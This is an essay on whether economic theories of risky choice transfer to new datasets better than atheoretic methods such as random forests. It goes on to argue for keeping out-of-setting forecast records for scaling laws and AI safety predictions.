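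In an example from Andrews and colleagues, people put a value of $3 on an even chance of $10 or nothing. Expected utility theory can fit this exactly, and so can a decision tree that predicts $3 for every gamble. People in a new group are offered a gamble that pays $20 one time in ten and $10 otherwise, and they value it at $11. The fitted theory predicts a little under $11, but the tree still predicts $3.

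### Would a better baseline close the gap?

In the same example, the result depends heavily on the baseline. The new gamble pays $11 on average, so the naive rule of valuing every gamble at its average payout matches people's valuation exactly. If we train the tree to predict the difference between people's valuation and the average payout, it learns a difference of −$2 from the first gamble and predicts $9 for the new one. Subtracting the average payout before training thus removes three-quarters of the tree's error, without any theory of how people treat risk.

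The real comparison has a related weakness, because neither atheoretic method is a good choice for extrapolation. A random forest averages valuations from its training data, so it can't predict one higher than any it has seen. The kernel regression's predictions drift towards zero for gambles unlike its training examples. Andrews and colleagues also left both methods at their default settings. They reasonably explained that tuning them within the training group made transfer worse, but they didn't try methods designed to transfer. When they fitted both the theories and the atheoretic methods to three groups at once, the gap between them shrank.

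Three of the 44 groups may account for much of the most striking number, the 95th percentile. In these groups only the probabilities of the prizes varied, so no algorithm could learn from them how valuations depend on the prizes themselves. For transfers from these groups, the forest's error averaged about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times for all other transfers. These transfers make up 129 of the 1,892 pairs, or 7 per cent, which is enough to have a large effect on the 95th percentile.

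Still, 1.4 is a real advantage. The theories also transferred better when Andrews and colleagues treated each paper as a single group, and the forest rarely did much better than prospect theory on any pair.

It is less clear that the theories' claims about risk produce the advantage, since the theories are also much simpler than a forest. Muckley, Saal and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning*, note that complex algorithms often beat simple regressions when the test cases resemble the training data, and they turn to simpler models for cases that don't. A simple regression need not contain any theory of its subject. Before crediting prospect theory with the transfer, we would want to see it beat an equally simple formula chosen only for its smooth shape.

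### Redeeming a promise of future transfer

When a theory performs only as well as its baseline, its proponents can still promise that it will outperform the baseline when conditions change. Unless they specify those conditions, no result can count against the promise, because after each failure they can say the right conditions haven't arrived yet.

The LessWrong post *the pea the mouse and the llm* gives the other side. Its author works on interpretability and is often asked to prove that results from small models and toy data will apply to large language models. The post retells a story about Judah Folkman, who had discovered two drugs that cured cancer in mice by stopping new blood vessels from growing. When a reporter asked what this meant for cancer research, Folkman replied that if you were a mouse with cancer, he could probably cure you. Doctors have since treated millions of people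 with therapies of this kind.

This story is a fair reply to anyone who demands proof of transfer before allowing the research. But people tell it only because the therapy worked, so it is weak evidence that a particular toy result will transfer. To judge how well a cure in mice predicts a cure in people, we would also have to count the drugs that cured mice and did nothing for people. Folkman's answer is a good model for theorists because he claimed no more than he had shown.

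A record of earlier transfers would be better evidence. Andrews and colleagues discuss forecasts of what will happen after a policy change, where the data from before and after can't be treated as two draws from the same population. They note that their method still works if there are enough earlier pairs of before-and-after data. If a theory has made 19 such forecasts and the next case is of the same sort, the chance that its error will be larger than all the previous ones is at most one in 20. After only four forecasts, the limit is one in five.

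Researchers could build such a record for scaling laws or learning-rate rules. They would treat each combination of network design and type of text as a separate setting, fit the theory's constants in some settings and forecast the results in others. Holding out random training runs wouldn't be enough, because those runs would come from settings already used to fit the theory. The baselines should include a simple curve and a flexible algorithm, both given the same data. The theorist would also say beforehand where the theory should fail. If it failed there and worked elsewhere, that would be good evidence that the theorist understands its limits. If it only matched the simple curve across many new settings, its defenders should give up the claim that it transfers better, although the theory might still be true.

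Such a record is hardest to build for the uses that matter most in AI safety. A new model may be more capable than every earlier one, so it can't simply be counted as another case of the same kind. Some failures are also too rare to show up in tests, which is why the Alignment Research Center has to test its estimates first on events common enough to count. Even if successive models were similar enough, a company that released two a year would need nine and a half years to provide 19 tests. Theorists who expect people to rely on their forecasts later should therefore record forecasts for current models, even when no decision depends on them.
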